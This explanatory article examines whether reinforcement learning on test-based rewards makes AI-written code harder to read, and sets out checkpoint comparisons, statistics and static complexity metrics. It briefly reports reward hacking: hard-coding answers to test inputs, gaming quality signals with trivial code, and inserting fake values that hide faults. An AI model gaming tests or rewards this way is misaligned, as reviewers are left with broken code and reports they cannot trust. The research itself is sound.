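# Measuring whether training makes AI-written code harder to read

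## What readability drift is and why training might cause it

Large language models now write a large share of new software, and their developers judge that software mostly by running it, usually with unit tests. A unit test is a short program that runs a piece of code on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the right answers. Developers also use these tests in training, rewarding a model only when its code passes. A test result depends only on what the code does when it runs, so two programs that behave alike get the same result even if one takes a reader a minute to understand and the other takes an hour.

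*Readability drift* is a change, for better or worse, in the readability or comprehensibility of a model's programs, on the same tasks, from one training checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights) to a later one. People still review, repair and extend the code models write, and a change for the worse makes that work harder, yet few researchers have looked for side effects of this kind. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of techniques for improving generated code and found only 70 that measured any quality besides the one the technique targeted.

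### Readability, comprehensibility, complexity and maintainability

*Readability* is how easy a person judges a piece of code to be to read. *Comprehensibility*, which some papers call understandability, is how quickly and correctly a person works out what the code does. *From Absolute to Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction* (De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro, 2026) describes reading as processing text and syntax, and comprehension as also requiring a mental model of the program's behaviour. *Evaluating Code Readability and Legibility* (2021) uses *legibility* only for layout, meaning spacing, indentation and line breaks.

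Readability and comprehensibility can differ a good deal in practice. *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (Wyrich, Bogner and Wagner, 2022) cites evidence from both code and prose that the two do not necessarily correlate. One of the data sets that De Silva and colleagues reuse gives an idea of the gap. It holds 440 measurements from students and professional developers who read Java methods, said whether they had understood them, and then answered three questions about each method's behaviour. In 304 cases the reader claimed to have understood the method, but in 227 of those they got at least one question wrong.

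*On the Effect of Code Regularity on Comprehension* (Jbara and Feitelson, 2014) uses *complexity* to mean whatever makes code hard to understand. Tools approximate it with counts taken from the code's text, such as the number of lines or the cyclomatic complexity (the number of independent paths through a function, roughly its decision points plus one). *Maintainability* is broader. ISO/IEC 25010:2023, as arc42 reproduces it, defines it as how effectively and efficiently the intended maintainers can modify a product. That depends on comprehension, but also on how the parts of a system fit together and on who the maintainers are.

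Jbara and Feitelson found that long code can be easier to understand than a shorter equivalent. They wrote three versions of a function that returns the most frequent digits in a number, and gave each of 64 students one version to explain, debug and extend. One version had 125 lines and a cyclomatic complexity of 32 because it repeated a nearly identical block for every digit. Another sorted the digits first, which reduced it to 48 lines and a complexity of 11. Readers of the long version scored 50.2 out of 100 on average, while readers of the sorting version scored 23.0. Length itself was not an advantage, since readers of the third version, which had 29 lines, scored 39.4, not significantly different from the long version's score. The repetition seems to have made the long version manageable, because a reader who understood one block could understand the rest. The subjects were students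 and the function was an exercise, but a second experiment with two image-processing functions gave a similar result.

Research on "atoms of confusion" studies short, obscure code patterns that lead programmers to misread what a program does. Langhout and Aniche (2021), in *Atoms of Confusion in Java*, asked computer science students, most of them in their first year, to predict the output of small programs. One pattern makes a decision with a logical "or" whose right-hand side changes a variable only when the left-hand side is false. Students got 22 of 27 such programs wrong, against 8 of 28 when an ordinary "if" did the same job. Another pattern writes a number with a leading zero, so that Java reads 013 as eleven. Students gave 16 wrong answers out of 20 for this pattern, against 10 out of 22 for a more explicit version. Yet when 18 students saw both versions side by side, only 5 found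 the leading zero more confusing and 8 found the explicit version more confusing, so a survey of opinions would have ranked the two in the wrong order.

In its account of the original research, *Does Confusing Code Confuse LLMs?* (2026) notes that every atom of confusion has a less confusing alternative that is functionally equivalent. A unit test therefore gives both versions the same score.

### The stages of training

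A coding model usually goes through several kinds of training, and the text of a program plays a different role in each. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) describes the sequence.

A *base model* learns only to predict the next token, a word or fragment of a word, in a large body of text and code. For a sequence x₁, …, x_T, training raises the probability

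P(x) = ∏ P(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}).

The objective favours code that resembles existing code. Names, idioms and comments are all tokens, so the model learns to imitate them, along with common mistakes. Training at this stage does not involve running the code. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) typically keeps the same kind of objective but trains on example answers that developers have chosen. If those examples are readable, the model learns to write readable code, whether or not anyone intended that.

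*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains the coding model to produce answers that people prefer, rather than to imitate examples. Raters compare answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their preferences, and further training pushes the coding model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Readability can now affect the reward directly, but only as raters perceive it. A rater who does not run the code may also approve a program that looks right but fails.

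*Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards* (RLVR) replaces the raters with an automatic check. Willison (2025) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's review of that year, which called RLVR the de facto new major stage of training. In a teaching example from *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward function saves the candidate program and its tests in a temporary folder, runs the tests, and returns 1.0 if they all pass or 0.0 if any test fails or three seconds go by. Speed affects the reward only through the time limit, and variable names, comments, duplicated logic and unreachable branches have no effect on it, provided the program still runs.

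Real training rewards often include more than this. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, recommends basing the reward for code generation mainly on execution results. It reserves preference rewards for secondary goals and grants them only when the code works. A developer who follows that advice can include readability in the reward, but has to choose to do so.

### The case for drift

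The best-known statement of the worry is a short note that faul_sname added in 2025 to *faul_sname's Shortform* (2023), a running page of posts on the forum LessWrong. The note contrasts two Python functions that both find each graph node's distance from the nearest of several starting points.

The version in the style of the original GPT-4 is short. It marks every distance as unknown, puts the starting points in a queue, and works through the queue, filling in the distance for each neighbour it has not yet reached. A reader who knows the algorithm recognises it at once, but the code fails because its last line uses a variable that the function never defines.

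The version in the style of later models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, is several times as long. It opens with type annotations and a block of documentation, handles an empty graph and an empty list of starts, removes duplicate starts, and checks that every node number is within bounds. faul_sname expects it to work, but some of its checks can never affect the result. It tests a node's bounds again even though out-of-bounds nodes are never queued, and it handles finding a shorter path to a node already visited, which cannot happen in this kind of search.

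faul_sname offers the two functions as illustrations of what each model would write, without a sample of actual outputs, and the models differ in much more than their rewards. The note is useful mainly for the mechanism faul_sname describes. The older model imitated existing code and then learned to please raters. Newer models must produce code that runs and works the first time, so training penalises a bug heavily, even in an idiomatic program, and a redundant check lightly, if at all.

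Suppose a program earns a reward of 1 if it passes its tests and 0 if it fails. If a plain version passes with probability p and a version with an extra guard passes with probability p + δ, the guard raises the expected reward by δ, and the added lines don't reduce it. The reward therefore favors any guard with a positive δ, even if the gain is small and the code becomes tedious to read. A guard that can never trigger has a δ of zero, so this argument doesn't directly cover it. To explain such guards, we also have to assume that models learn a habit of checking inputs on tasks where it helps and carry it over to tasks where it does nothing.

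Training could also reinforce needless code by accident. In another thread on the same page, the commenter 1a3orn compared strange words in o3's written reasoning to an athlete's superstitions, because when a long attempt succeeds, training reinforces everything that happened along the way, useful or not. The comment was not about code, but the same explanation could apply.

Other developers have complained of the same style. Karpathy (2025) wrote that reinforcement learning had left models "mortally terrified of exceptions", the error signals that stop a program when something goes wrong. Someone replied that models even insert fake values so that a function can never fail. If so, the guards add lines and also hide faults from whoever has to find them. These complaints are impressions from use, and they cannot separate the effect of the reward from that of the training data.

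Training may also make code longer for separate reasons. Kadam cites work on RLHF in which longer answers accounted for most of the gain in reward. Kadam also cites work on GRPO, a common algorithm for RLVR, that found a bias that artificially lengthens responses, especially wrong ones. Neither study examined code quality. A response also includes the model's reasoning, and Kadam knows of no direct measurement of whether longer reasoning leads to longer code.

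The commenter "p" replied to faul_sname with a different symptom. o3 left out comments and even deleted existing ones, and p wondered whether shorter code earned a better reward. Most of the other replies discussed remedies. Nathan Helm-Burger blamed poor graders, which he thought engineers could improve, and suggested collecting examples of code that works "in a gross way" to train against. Bronson Schoen pointed out that models in training never have to maintain the code they write. He expected them to write cleaner code once they do, and later to adopt design patterns that suit a group of cooperating agents but might not suit people. faul_sname expected a fix sooner than that, because models already review code well enough to supply a reward and the remaining work is tedious but not new. Garrett Baker was less sure that the style would disappear, because as model-written code makes up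 more of the training data, future base models may learn the style before any reinforcement learning starts.

All of these remedies change the reward or the data, so people who propose them accept the mechanism and dispute only how long it will last. It is uncertain how well the remedies would work. Kadam found that models trained against a single automated quality signal tend to game it, in some cases by writing trivial code.

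### The case for no drift, or for improvement

Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Srivastava and Aggarwal explain it as a way to stop a model from degenerating into gibberish that exploits flaws in the reward. In its usual form, training maximises

E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where r is the reward, π the model in training, π₀ the starting model, KL a measure of how far their outputs diverge, and β the weight of the penalty. If the starting model writes readable code, the penalty holds the new one near it.

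How near the penalty keeps the model to its starting point depends on β, and a habit that incurs only a small penalty can still spread. As an invented example, suppose β is 0.01 and the starting model adds a certain guard to 30% of its programs. Raising that share to 90% adds about 0.79 to the divergence, which lowers the reward by about 0.008. The change still raises the reward overall if the guard increases the chance of passing by more than about 1.3 percentage points in the programs that gain it. If the guard never affects a test, the penalty pulls the share back towards 30%. The penalty should therefore restrain useless clutter better than it restrains clutter that occasionally helps a program pass.

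Preference rewards may also favour tidy code, since raters can see it. Whether they do depends on the raters, and the length effect that Kadam cites suggests that raters can favour length as well as tidiness.

A test reward might indirectly discourage obscure code, because code that confuses people may also be hard for the model. *Does Confusing Code Confuse LLMs?* cites a finding that models' perplexity, a measure of how poorly they predict the next token, rises at the same places in confusing code where human readers show physiological signs of confusion. A model that loses track of its own program will fail more tests, so the reward might protect against tangled logic, but it would do little against a long run of simple, pointless checks.

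Average code length and complexity can rise legitimately because a stronger model solves harder tasks, which need more code, even if it handles any given task the same way as before. Kadam found that maintainability rises with capability across thirteen current models. These models differ in size and data as well as training, so the result is evidence against a general decline but doesn't isolate the effect of any reward.

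### What would tell the explanations apart

Readability drift over training is different from the decay of a codebase, and a model could show either without the other. When an agent keeps extending its own program, the code may get worse at each step, as Kadam reports from one benchmark, even though the model's weights stay fixed. In drift, the weights change while the task stays the same.

For drift proper, the explanations predict different patterns.

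| Explanation | What to expect | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Tests reward defensive code | Guards multiply after RLVR, on tasks the model could already solve | Delete guards one at a time and rerun the tests, including tests the model never trained on |
| Training favours length as such | Comments, documentation and explanation grow along with the logic | Count each kind of text separately, at every stage |
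| Harder tasks need more code | Averages rise, but the difference vanishes on tasks that both checkpoints solve | Compare the checkpoints task by task |
| The penalty holds style in place | The change shrinks as β grows | Train twice from the same start with different values of β |

A similar experiment could use the remedies from the LessWrong thread. Developers could train two copies of a model on the same tasks, rewarding one only for passing tests and the other for both passing tests and modifying its own earlier code, and see whether their coding styles diverge.

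None of these checks shows that people understand the later code less well. Showing that requires human measures, which De Silva and colleagues sort into ratings, correctness and time. If programs get longer but readers stay as quick and accurate as before, the model has become wordier without making its code harder to understand. If ratings hold steady but readers give fewer correct answers, the drift resembles the leading zero in Java, and asking developers to rate the code will not detect it.

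## Setting up a fair comparison between checkpoints

Researchers measure readability drift by giving two checkpoints the same programming tasks and comparing the programs they write. The hard part is making sure that any difference comes from training, and not from the prompts, the sampling or the mix of tasks each checkpoint solves. The procedure below needs the saved weights from a training run, so the developer usually has to carry it out or share the weights.

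### Choosing the checkpoints

All the checkpoints should come from one run, so that they share an architecture, pre-training data and SFT examples. The comparison needs the SFT checkpoint where reinforcement learning started, the final checkpoint, and several in between. *CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a workable template. The researchers trained MiMo-V2.5 by reinforcement learning on 5,545 coding tasks and tested it every five steps, from step 0 to step 70. Each test used the same 200 held-out tasks, three attempts per task and identical settings.

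The comparison includes intermediate checkpoints because a single checkpoint can mislead. In *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2026) saved 12 checkpoints while fine-tuning the base model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on example answers. They tested each one on SAFIM, a benchmark in which the model fills a gap in existing code. The base model scored 48.0, and the last five checkpoints scored 50.5, 37.4, 48.2, 50.9 and 45.3. If the researchers had kept only one checkpoint, they could have reported a large drop or an improvement, depending on which one they kept. These scores measure correctness, but measures of style may fluctuate in the same way.

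Someone should also read a sample of programs from each checkpoint. *Lightweight Yet Secure* (2026), a paper on training small models to write secure scripts, recommends this to catch reward hacking, where a model earns the reward without doing the task. A program that checks for the test inputs and returns hard-coded answers can be very short, and a few such programs would make a checkpoint's code look simpler on average.

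### Why the base model is a poor starting point

It is tempting to compare the base model with the finished one, since developers often release both. But that difference has two parts:

final − base = (SFT − base) + (final − SFT).

If SFT lowers average complexity by one point and reinforcement learning raises it by one, comparing the base model with the final checkpoint shows no change. SFT can have large effects on its own. Chang and colleagues examined samples of 50 failed outputs on a gap-filling benchmark and found unnecessary extra code in 10% of the base model's failures and 48% of those from its instruction-tuned version. Only the difference between the SFT checkpoint and later ones is evidence about the effect of reinforcement learning.

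Skipping SFT would remove the problem, but reinforcement learning may then fail. *Lightweight Yet Secure* applied it directly to a small base model, and the intermediate results were so bad that the researchers stopped the run early. After SFT, reinforcement learning raised the success rate from 77.6% to 87.0% in one epoch (one pass through the data).

A base model is still worth including because it shows the style that pre-training alone produces. It needs a different kind of prompt, though, because it may continue a bare request for a function with another exercise or a paragraph of discussion. The usual fix is a *few-shot* prompt, which begins with a few solved examples in a fixed format so that the model is likely to continue with another solution.

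However, the base model will probably imitate the style of the examples, such as long comments or short variable names. Researchers can give every checkpoint the same examples, then repeat the test with a second set in a different style to see how much the results change. Chang and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by comparing base and tuned models on unfinished code, which both can continue. They left the base model out of benchmarks that wrap the task in a chat template, the markers that separate a user's request from the answer.

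### Holding the conditions fixed

Every checkpoint should be tested with the same prompt wording, output format and sampling temperature. Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. Lowering it makes results steadier, but Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against adjusting it for that purpose. A low temperature changes what is measured, because it yields mostly the model's most likely solution and hides the range of programs users would receive.

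Tool access matters because a model that can run and revise its code may write a different program from one that has a single attempt. The limit on output length also matters. In the run by Ye and colleagues, the model's attempts grew longer as training went on, so a tight limit would cut off more of the later checkpoint's work and leave only the shorter programs to compare.

Many current models reason in text before they answer, and this reasoning can hide drift completely. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned a reasoning model on medical advice and varied how much of it was harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers to unrelated questions about its own interests and its acceptance of oversight looked no different from those of a model trained on correct advice until 90% of the advice was harmful. With reasoning off,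 answers from the same weights shifted steadily as the harmful share rose. Nobody has shown that coding style behaves like this, but the test takes little extra work, so it makes sense to compare checkpoints both with reasoning on and with it off.

### Drawing and storing programs

A model writes a different program each time, so researchers should collect several programs for each task. They should store each one exactly as the model produced it, along with the prompt, random seed, checkpoint and test results. Chang and colleagues warn that benchmark software often cleans up outputs before running them, which removes surplus text and code that a user would have to read. Programs that fail the tests are also worth keeping, since they show what the comparison leaves out. With a full archive, researchers can later apply a new metric or choose programs for human readers without running the model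 again.

### Later checkpoints solve harder tasks

Readability comparisons normally use only programs that pass their tests. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) points out that an incorrect program may look short and simple because part of the solution is missing. But this restriction doesn't solve the problem raised earlier, that a better model solves more of the hard tasks, which need more code.

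In Huang and colleagues' data, correct programs by one model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, averaged 11 lines on easy tasks and 41 on hard ones, and their average cyclomatic complexity rose from 4.6 to 14.5. Reinforcement learning changes the mix of easy and hard problems that a model solves. In *DRIVE* (2025), which trains models for competitive programming, reinforcement learning after SFT raised the solve rate by 17% on one set of easier problems and by 58% on much harder ones from Codeforces, a contest site. These are relative gains, and the absolute gain on Codeforces was smaller, from 11.5% to 18.2%. The relative gains matter here because they determine how the share of hard problems in the solved set changes.

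This can badly distort an average. In an invented example, checkpoint A solves 400 tasks with programs whose mean complexity is 6.0. Checkpoint B, from later in the run, solves 600 with a mean of 7.5. The programs appear to have become 25% more complex.

| Tasks | Number | Mean for A | Mean for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both solve | 380 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Only A solves | 20 | 7.9 | – |
| Only B solves | 220 | – | 10.1 |
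| Everything A solves | 400 | 6.0 | – |
| Everything B solves | 600 | – | 7.5 |

On the 380 tasks that both checkpoints solve, the gap is 0.1 instead of 1.5. Almost all of the apparent change comes from the 220 tasks that only B solves, whose mean is (600 × 7.5 − 380 × 6.0) / 220, or about 10.1.

A *matched comparison* therefore uses only the tasks that both checkpoints solve. The later checkpoint may also fail tasks that the earlier one solved, sometimes many. On SAFIM's 17,720 problems, Chang and colleagues found 2,144 that only the 7-billion-parameter base model solved and 1,868 that only its tuned version solved. A report should give the number of tasks solved by both checkpoints, by only the earlier one, and by only the later one, as the table does.

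Matching by task doesn't remove every selection effect. Suppose checkpoint A passes a task once in eight attempts and checkpoint B passes it every time. A's one success may be unusually careful, full of the guards that B writes routinely. The two checkpoints would then look alike even though A's typical program had no guards. To check for this, researchers can repeat the analysis on tasks that both checkpoints pass nearly every time.

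The matched comparison also doesn't measure how readable B's programs are on the harder tasks that only B solves. In the example, these programs make up more than a third of B's working code, and they may be the ones people most need to review. A has no correct programs for these tasks to compare them with. Drawing many more attempts from A might produce a few, but lucky successes may not be typical of A's code. Another option is to compare B's programs with reference solutions. Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025) do something similar in *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, where they count how many passing programs are less complex than a solution supplied with the benchmark. If B's programs were 1.1 times as complex as the reference on shared tasks and 1.6 times as complex on the new ones, that would be a reason to worry about B's code on the new tasks, but it wouldn't show a change from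 A.

### Paired differences

The matched comparison works best one task at a time. Let aᵢ be the average score of A's passing programs on task i, and bᵢ the average for B's. The paired difference is

dᵢ = bᵢ − aᵢ,

and the estimate of drift over the n tasks that both solve is

D = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n.

Every task has the same weight, however many of its programs passed. *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) uses this estimator to test whether coding agents write simpler code when they receive complexity measurements as they work.

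Pairing doesn't change the estimate, since D equals the gap between the two matched averages, but it makes the estimate more precise. Most of the variation in complexity comes from the tasks, and subtracting within a task removes it. If scores in the invented example have a standard deviation of 4 across tasks and a correlation of 0.9 between the two checkpoints, treating the checkpoints as separate samples gives a 95% interval for D of about −0.47 to 0.67. The paired calculation narrows it to about −0.08 to 0.28.

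Drawing more programs per task reduces only part of the remaining error. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates noise in a model's answers from noise due to the choice of questions. With k programs per task from each checkpoint, the variance of D is roughly

(σ_task² + (σ_A² + σ_B²) / k) / n,

where σ_task is the spread of the true differences between tasks, and σ_A and σ_B are the spreads among each checkpoint's programs for the same task. A larger k shrinks only the second term, while a larger n shrinks everything. Once k is large enough to make the second term small, new tasks are a better use of the budget than more programs.

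### Raw counts and counts per 100 lines

Some metrics count things, such as style warnings or nested loops, and these counts tend to be higher in longer programs. Huang and colleagues adjust for length by calculating findings per 100 source lines, using the total findings and total lines across a group of programs. For Qwen3-235B-A22B, findings from the code checker Pylint rose from 5.19 per correct program on easy tasks to 13.87 on hard ones because the harder programs were longer, while findings per 100 lines fell from 45.68 to 33.78.

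Dividing the number of warnings by the length of the code suits comparisons between tasks of different sizes, but it can mislead when the task stays the same. Suppose checkpoint A solves a task in 20 lines with 4 warnings, and checkpoint B solves it in 40 lines with 6. The density falls from 20 to 15 warnings per 100 lines, yet a reader has twice as much code to read and more problems to deal with. When both checkpoints solve the same task, extra length may be part of the drift, and dividing by length can hide it. Researchers should report the raw count, the number of lines and the density, and treat a fall in density as an improvement only if the raw count hasn't risen.

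### How uncertain the estimate is

The bootstrap is a simple way to get an interval for D. A computer draws n tasks at random, with replacement, from the n matched tasks, keeps all the programs from both checkpoints for each task drawn, and recalculates D. It repeats this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Ye and colleagues resample whole tasks this way, keeping all of a task's checkpoints together.

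Resampling individual programs would be a mistake, because eight programs for the same task tend to be similar and carry much less information than eight programs for different tasks. *evalci* (2026), a software library for this kind of analysis, cites evidence that accounting for repeated samples can make standard errors more than three times as large as naive ones.

Tasks may also be related. Anthropic's *statistical approach to model evals* recommends grouping questions that come from the same source, such as several questions about one passage. For code, the equivalent is grouping tasks from the same software project. Chapados and colleagues had 35 tasks from only six projects, with 21 tasks from one project. Seven of eight effects on complexity had intervals that excluded zero when they treated the tasks as independent, but only four did when they grouped the tasks by project.

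Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual formulas, which rely on the central limit theorem, estimate uncertainty poorly with fewer than a few hundred data points. The bootstrap doesn't solve this problem, because its intervals can also be too narrow when there are few tasks or projects to resample.

Kaplan adds a *null test* of the whole procedure, which compares two independent samples from the same model. For code, researchers would draw two batches of programs from checkpoint A and analyse them as if they came from different checkpoints. The estimated difference should be close to zero, and if it isn't, something in the pipeline is wrong. Kaplan also induces changes of known size to see whether the method detects them. Researchers would do this for code by inserting a redundant guard into 5%, 10% and 20% of A's programs and finding the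 smallest share that the metrics detect.

An interval that includes zero doesn't show that nothing changed. Kaplan recommends deciding beforehand how small a change must be to count as negligible. If that limit were half a point of complexity, the interval from −0.08 to 0.28 would support a claim of no meaningful drift on the matched tasks, but an interval from −0.9 to 1.1 would not support a conclusion either way.

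#### Many metrics

Researchers can count dozens of things in code. If they test 20 independent metrics at the 5% level and none has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Holm's procedure, a common correction, compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next smallest with 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Testing each metric at ten checkpoints multiplies the number of tests by ten, so it helps to name one metric and one pair of checkpoints as the main comparison and treat the rest as exploratory.

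#### More than one training run

These intervals apply only to the two checkpoints compared. They don't show whether repeating the training would produce the same drift, because a run with a different random seed would process the data in a different order and might result in a model with a different coding style. Sampling more programs or adding more tasks can't show this either.

Researchers have to repeat the training and treat each run as one observation. Suppose three runs give drifts of 0.1, 0.6 and −0.1. Their mean is 0.2, but the 95% interval runs from about −0.7 to 1.1. A team that can afford only three runs should report each run's result as well as the average. Repeated attempts by the same trained model, which many papers also call seeds, are not a substitute for repeated training runs.

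### Control runs

A clear difference between the SFT checkpoint and the final one shows that something in the reinforcement learning stage changed the code. The test reward is one possible cause. Others are the new tasks, the many additional updates, and the learning algorithm, which may have its own bias towards long answers.

One control is a second training run that starts from the same SFT checkpoint and uses the same tasks, algorithm and number of steps, but a different reward. Researchers then compare the two final checkpoints on tasks that both solve. The choice of reward is likely to matter. *RLPF* (2026) rewards models for how well their programs perform, and reports that training shifted the model's preference among correct programs towards faster ones. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) found that average output length shifted with the reward,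 and that some mixed rewards produced much longer outputs without a matching gain in accuracy.

Any alternative reward will also influence how the model writes code, so the choice should depend on the explanation being tested. For example, to test whether models add guards because guards help them pass tests, one run could use tests with only ordinary inputs and another could add empty, malformed and extreme inputs. If the explanation is right, guards should increase more in the second run. If they increase equally in both, the tests are probably not the cause.

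The other control is SFT on the same tasks for a similar number of updates, without reinforcement learning. The model learns the style of the solutions it is fine-tuned on, which makes it difficult to decide whose solutions to use. When Yin and colleagues fine-tuned six models on solutions selected for low complexity, the share of passing programs simpler than the benchmark's own solution rose from between 10% and 46% to at least 96%. Using solutions written by the SFT checkpoint avoids importing another author's style. But keeping only the solutions that pass favours whatever helps a program pass, so this control contains a weak form of the test reward. Using a random selection of the checkpoint's solutions, including failures, would avoid that but would train the model on wrong answers.

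Chapados and colleagues show how much a control can change the interpretation of a result, although they changed the agents' feedback, not their training. Some agents received complexity measurements and general advice on writing maintainable code, while others received only the advice. On one benchmark, the advice alone cut Claude Haiku 5.5's erosion index, the share of complexity in overly complex functions, by 0.383. Adding the measurements cut it by a further 0.045. Without the advice-only group, the measurements would have seemed responsible for the whole improvement.

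### What to preregister

Before looking at any results, researchers should write down:

- the training runs, checkpoints, tasks and tests, with confirmation that none of the tasks appeared in training;
- the prompts, temperature, length limit, tools, reasoning setting and number of programs per task;
- what counts as solving a task, and how to treat crashes, timeouts and missing results;
- the main metric, the main pair of checkpoints, and the smallest change that would matter;
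- the unit to resample, the correction for multiple metrics, and the control comparisons;
- the conditions for excluding a task or adding another training run.

The rule for handling missing results can change a comparison's conclusion. In one analysis, Chapados and colleagues estimated that feedback lowered correctness by 1.7 percentage points, with an interval that included zero. The estimated drop was 4.0 points when they replaced missing results with zeros and 2.3 points when they used another unfavourable value, and both intervals excluded zero. They also added runs after seeing their first results, and labelled those runs as a later decision.

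Preregistration still allows exploration. Kaplan tried seven kinds of behaviour in a preliminary run and picked the two that had shifted most. Reusing the same questions in the final test would have biased the result, so he wrote new ones for both. Researchers who find a promising readability metric in a pilot can likewise test it on new tasks.

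## Computing automated readability and complexity scores

A team that has stored the programs from each checkpoint can score them all in minutes. The scores in this section are *static*, meaning a tool computes them from a program's text without running it. They count different things and can rank the same two programs differently for simplicity, so a team needs to know what each one counts before it chooses a main metric.

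A pair of Python functions will serve as the example throughout. Each takes a list of strings, one per ballot, and counts the votes for each name. An empty string is a blank ballot. The plain version has six lines:

```python
def count_votes(ballots):
    totals = {}
    for name in ballots:
        if name:
            totals[name] = totals.get(name, 0) + 1
    return totals
```

The guarded version adds redundant checks and a long docstring, the block of text at the top of a Python function that documents it:

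```python
def count_votes(ballots):
    """Count the votes for each candidate.
    Each ballot is a string with one name on it.
    A blank ballot is an empty string.
    Blank ballots do not count for anyone.
    The result maps each name to its votes.
    An empty list gives an empty dictionary.
    """
    totals = {}
    if ballots is None:
        return totals
    if len(ballots) == 0:
        return totals
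    for name in ballots:
        if name is not None:
            if name != "":
                if name not in totals:
                    totals[name] = 0
                totals[name] += 1
    return totals
```

Both versions return the same dictionary for any list of strings. Three of the guarded version's checks are unnecessary because the task never passes None instead of a list, looping over an empty list does nothing, and a string is never None.

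### Length and comments

Radon, a free measurement tool for Python, sorts the lines of a file into source lines, lines inside multi-line strings, comment-only lines and blank lines. The four counts should add up to the total, according to Radon's *Introduction to Code Metrics*. The plain function has 6 lines, all of them source lines. The guarded one has 20 lines, with 13 source lines and 7 in the docstring.

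Comment density is the number of comment lines divided by the total number of lines. Radon leaves docstrings out of its comment count, because Python treats them as strings, so both functions have a density of 0%. A second Radon figure includes multi-line strings and gives 0% for one and 35% for the other. A team that tracked only the first figure would not notice if a model stopped writing docstrings.

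Any such tool is worth testing on a file that someone has counted by hand. For example, Radon's API documentation includes a 12-line function with a 4-line docstring. The sample output lists 12 source lines, but the rule above gives 8.

Code length increases with any kind of padding, but it can't distinguish a useless check from a necessary step. Comment density has a similar weakness because a wrong comment raises it as much as a helpful one.

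### Cyclomatic complexity

Thomas McCabe introduced cyclomatic complexity in 1976. It treats a program as a graph in which the nodes are steps and the edges are the possible moves between them. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *code_transformed*, give the formula as

G = E − N + 2P,

where E is the number of edges, N the number of nodes and P the number of separate pieces, which is 1 for a single function. The plain function has five nodes: creating the dictionary, the loop test, the "if", the update and the return. Six edges connect them. One leads into the loop, two leave the loop test, two leave the "if", and one leads from the update back to the loop. The complexity is therefore 6 − 5 + 2 = 3.

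Tools usually get the same number by counting decisions and adding one. Radon adds a point for every "if", "elif", loop, "except" branch, assertion and Boolean operator, but nothing for "else". It also counts a comprehension (Python's one-line form of a loop) and any condition inside it, so rewriting a loop as a comprehension does not lower the score. The guarded function has five "if" statements and one loop, so its score is 7.

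Three of the four extra points come from redundant checks. The fourth comes from `if name not in totals`, a decision that the plain version leaves to Python's `get`. Cyclomatic complexity counts only the decisions written in the function itself, so replacing one with a library call lowers the score.

Cyclomatic complexity ignores how a function's decisions are arranged. *Cognitive Complexity* (Campbell, 2021) compares a function that sums prime numbers using nested loops with one that looks up the word for a number in a flat list of cases. Both have a cyclomatic complexity of 4, though the first is clearly harder to follow.

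### Cognitive complexity

SonarSource, a company that makes code checkers, designed cognitive complexity to fix this. An "if", a loop, a switch or a branch that catches an error costs one point plus one more for each level of nesting around it:

cost = 1 + nesting depth.

An "else" or "elif" adds one point at any depth, because the reader has already taken in the nesting at the "if". A sequence of identical Boolean operators adds one point regardless of its length, and a mixed sequence adds one point for each run of the same operator. Recursion adds one point, and an early return adds none. Under these rules, Campbell's prime-number function scores 7 and the word lookup scores 1.

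Under the nesting rule, scores rise quickly with depth. Five "if" statements in a row add 5 points, but five nested inside one another add 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15.

The plain function has a cognitive complexity of 3, with 1 for the loop and 2 for the "if" inside it. In the guarded function, the two checks at the top and the loop add 1 each, and the three nested tests inside the loop add 2, 3 and 4, for a total of 12. Cognitive complexity therefore quadruples, while cyclomatic complexity slightly more than doubles. Joining the first two tests in the loop with "and" would cut the cognitive score from 12 to 9 and leave the cyclomatic score at 7.

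A redundant guard adds less to cognitive complexity at the top of a function than deep inside a loop. If a model starts opening every function with two needless checks, the score rises by only 2 per function.

Cyclomatic and cognitive complexity also differ when summed over a whole program. Every function has a cyclomatic complexity of at least 1, so a program with many trivial functions gets a high cyclomatic total. Campbell, in *Cognitive Complexity, Because Testability != Understandability*, gives the example of a class with three one-line methods, which has a cyclomatic total of 3 and a cognitive total of 0.

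Implementations of cognitive complexity vary. LLVM's *readability-function-cognitive-complexity*, a check for C and C++ code, follows an older version of the specification and leaves out recursion. By default it warns only about functions that score above 25, so a model could double the complexity of most of its functions without triggering a warning. Recording the scores themselves is better than counting warnings.

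Cognitive complexity measures only control flow, so two hundred lines of dense arithmetic without a branch score 0. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner, 2020) found that it correlates with people's reading times and ratings, but the results for correctness were mixed.

### Halstead's volume, difficulty and effort

Maurice Halstead proposed his measures in a 1977 book. They treat a program as a sequence of tokens, each either an operator or an operand. According to SciTools' *Halstead*, operators include keywords, punctuation and symbols, while operands include names and literal values such as numbers. The measures are all calculated from four counts: the distinct operators (η₁), the distinct operands (η₂), and the total occurrences of each (N₁ and N₂).

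- Volume: V = (N₁ + N₂) · log₂(η₁ + η₂)
- Difficulty: D = (η₁ / 2) · (N₂ / η₂)
- Effort: E = D · V

Volume is the number of bits needed to encode the program if every token takes the same number of bits. Difficulty rises with the number of distinct operators and the average number of times each operand appears.

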